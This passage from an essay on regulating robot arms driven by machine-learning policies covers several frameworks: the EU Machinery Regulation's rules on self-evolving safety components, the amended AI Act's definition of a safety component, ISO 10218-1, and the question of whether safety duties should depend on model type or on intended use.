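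A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that need an independent assessment, two of which involve machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function, meaning they serve to remove or reduce a risk. The other covers machines with such systems built in.

The arm's policy for clearing the table does not perform a safety function, but a learned filter that stops the arm when a person comes too close does. An arm with such a filter could therefore need an independent assessment, while an arm with the same policy and a conventional distance sensor might not. The law is stricter about a learned safeguard than about the learned policy that makes the safeguard necessary. That is reasonable if the safeguard works whatever the policy does, but a distance sensor would not stop the arm from putting a plastic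 bowl on a burner.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. Most robot policies stop learning before they go on sale, so their behaviour arguably no longer evolves. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues instead that a trained model's complex behaviour evolved during training and appears when the machine is used, so most machine learning components will probably face the stricter requirements. Intertek would gain business from this broad reading, though that does not make it wrong. Both readings treat regression and generative policies alike, because developers can freeze either type or let it keep learning.

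The two laws also define "safety component" differently. Under the amended AI Act, a component qualifies if its purpose is to reduce risks or if its failure would endanger people or property. The arm's policy could qualify on the second ground, but it would be high-risk only if the product also needed an independent assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must be intended for safety, sold separately, and not needed for the machine to work. The policy meets none of these conditions.

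Suppose the manufacturer sells the arm with a regression policy and a customer later installs a generative one. The Machinery Regulation treats a digital change as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. The change could qualify if the generative policy moved the arm faster and the arm then needed a new guard connected to its safety controls, but changing the model type would not be enough if the arm moved as before.

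The European Commission can revise the list of machines that need stricter assessment, but it must consider the likelihood and severity of harm, including how many people are exposed, for how long, and whether they could avoid the harm. These criteria are close to the first two parts of a safety profile. The type of technology can also matter, because the Commission may place a seriously risky kind of machine in the strictest group if existing methods for assessing a new technology are too uncertain. It could apply this provision to generative policies if assessors could not test them reliably.

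The setting also determines which law applies. The Machinery Regulation excludes most road vehicles, machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and many electrical household appliances. It would normally cover a robot arm in a restaurant kitchen, but the same arm sold for home use might count as a household appliance and fall under other product laws.

### The international standard for industrial robots

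ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), also called ISO 10218-1, is the international standard for the design of industrial robots. Its section headings cover emergency stops, speed limits, stopping times and distances, keeping the robot apart from people, and limiting its force. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that robots in one of its two classes can exert. None of the headings concerns machine learning or how software chooses a movement.

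This makes sense for many injuries. If the gripper presses on someone's hand, the damage depends on the force, not on whether the policy sampled the movement. An engineer can measure that force without knowing how the policy works. But a robot could respect every limit on speed and force and still pour hot coffee into a child's lap. The standard does not cover that situation, because it applies to workplaces that exclude the public and have adult operators.

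In this edition, ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot", a common name for robots designed to work beside people, because it says only an application can be collaborative. The same arm may be safe when it moves foam blocks and dangerous when it holds a knife. The term "generative robot" has the same problem, since it leaves out what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

### Separate categories or rules based on use

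The best argument for separate categories is that some harms and some tests depend on the type of model. A rule against fake sexual images has to mention generated images. An assessor needs to know whether a robot policy samples its actions, because sampling can produce different movements from the same camera image, and loss on held-out data can be a misleading guide to a generative policy's errors. Rules based only on use would also apply late to a general-purpose model. By the time someone connected it to a robot, hundreds of other products might share the same fault.

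The main argument against basing a robot's safety duties on these categories is that a manufacturer could change the label without making the robot safer. Pan and colleagues' two-step policy uses no random numbers when it runs, yet it succeeded about as often as a generative policy on precise tasks. If generative policies had stricter duties, a manufacturer could avoid them by switching to the two-step policy, or switch the other way if regression policies had stricter duties.

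Companies can also avoid rules based on use, because the provider states what a product is for. A company might describe its robot arm as a convenience, and the EU does not count AI used solely for convenience as a safety component. The amended AI Act limits this loophole by including any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the company calls it. Someone still has to judge that danger before an accident happens. When the Commission assesses a category of machinery, it must consider accident data from at least the previous four years, but there may be no such data for a new kind of home robot.

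Under the EU's approach to the surgical robot, the manufacturer's duties depend on what the robot does to patients. The type of model affects only which assessor is qualified to examine it. The manufacturer therefore has little reason to choose a policy because it is labeled predictive or generative, but someone who knows how to test the robot still examines it.
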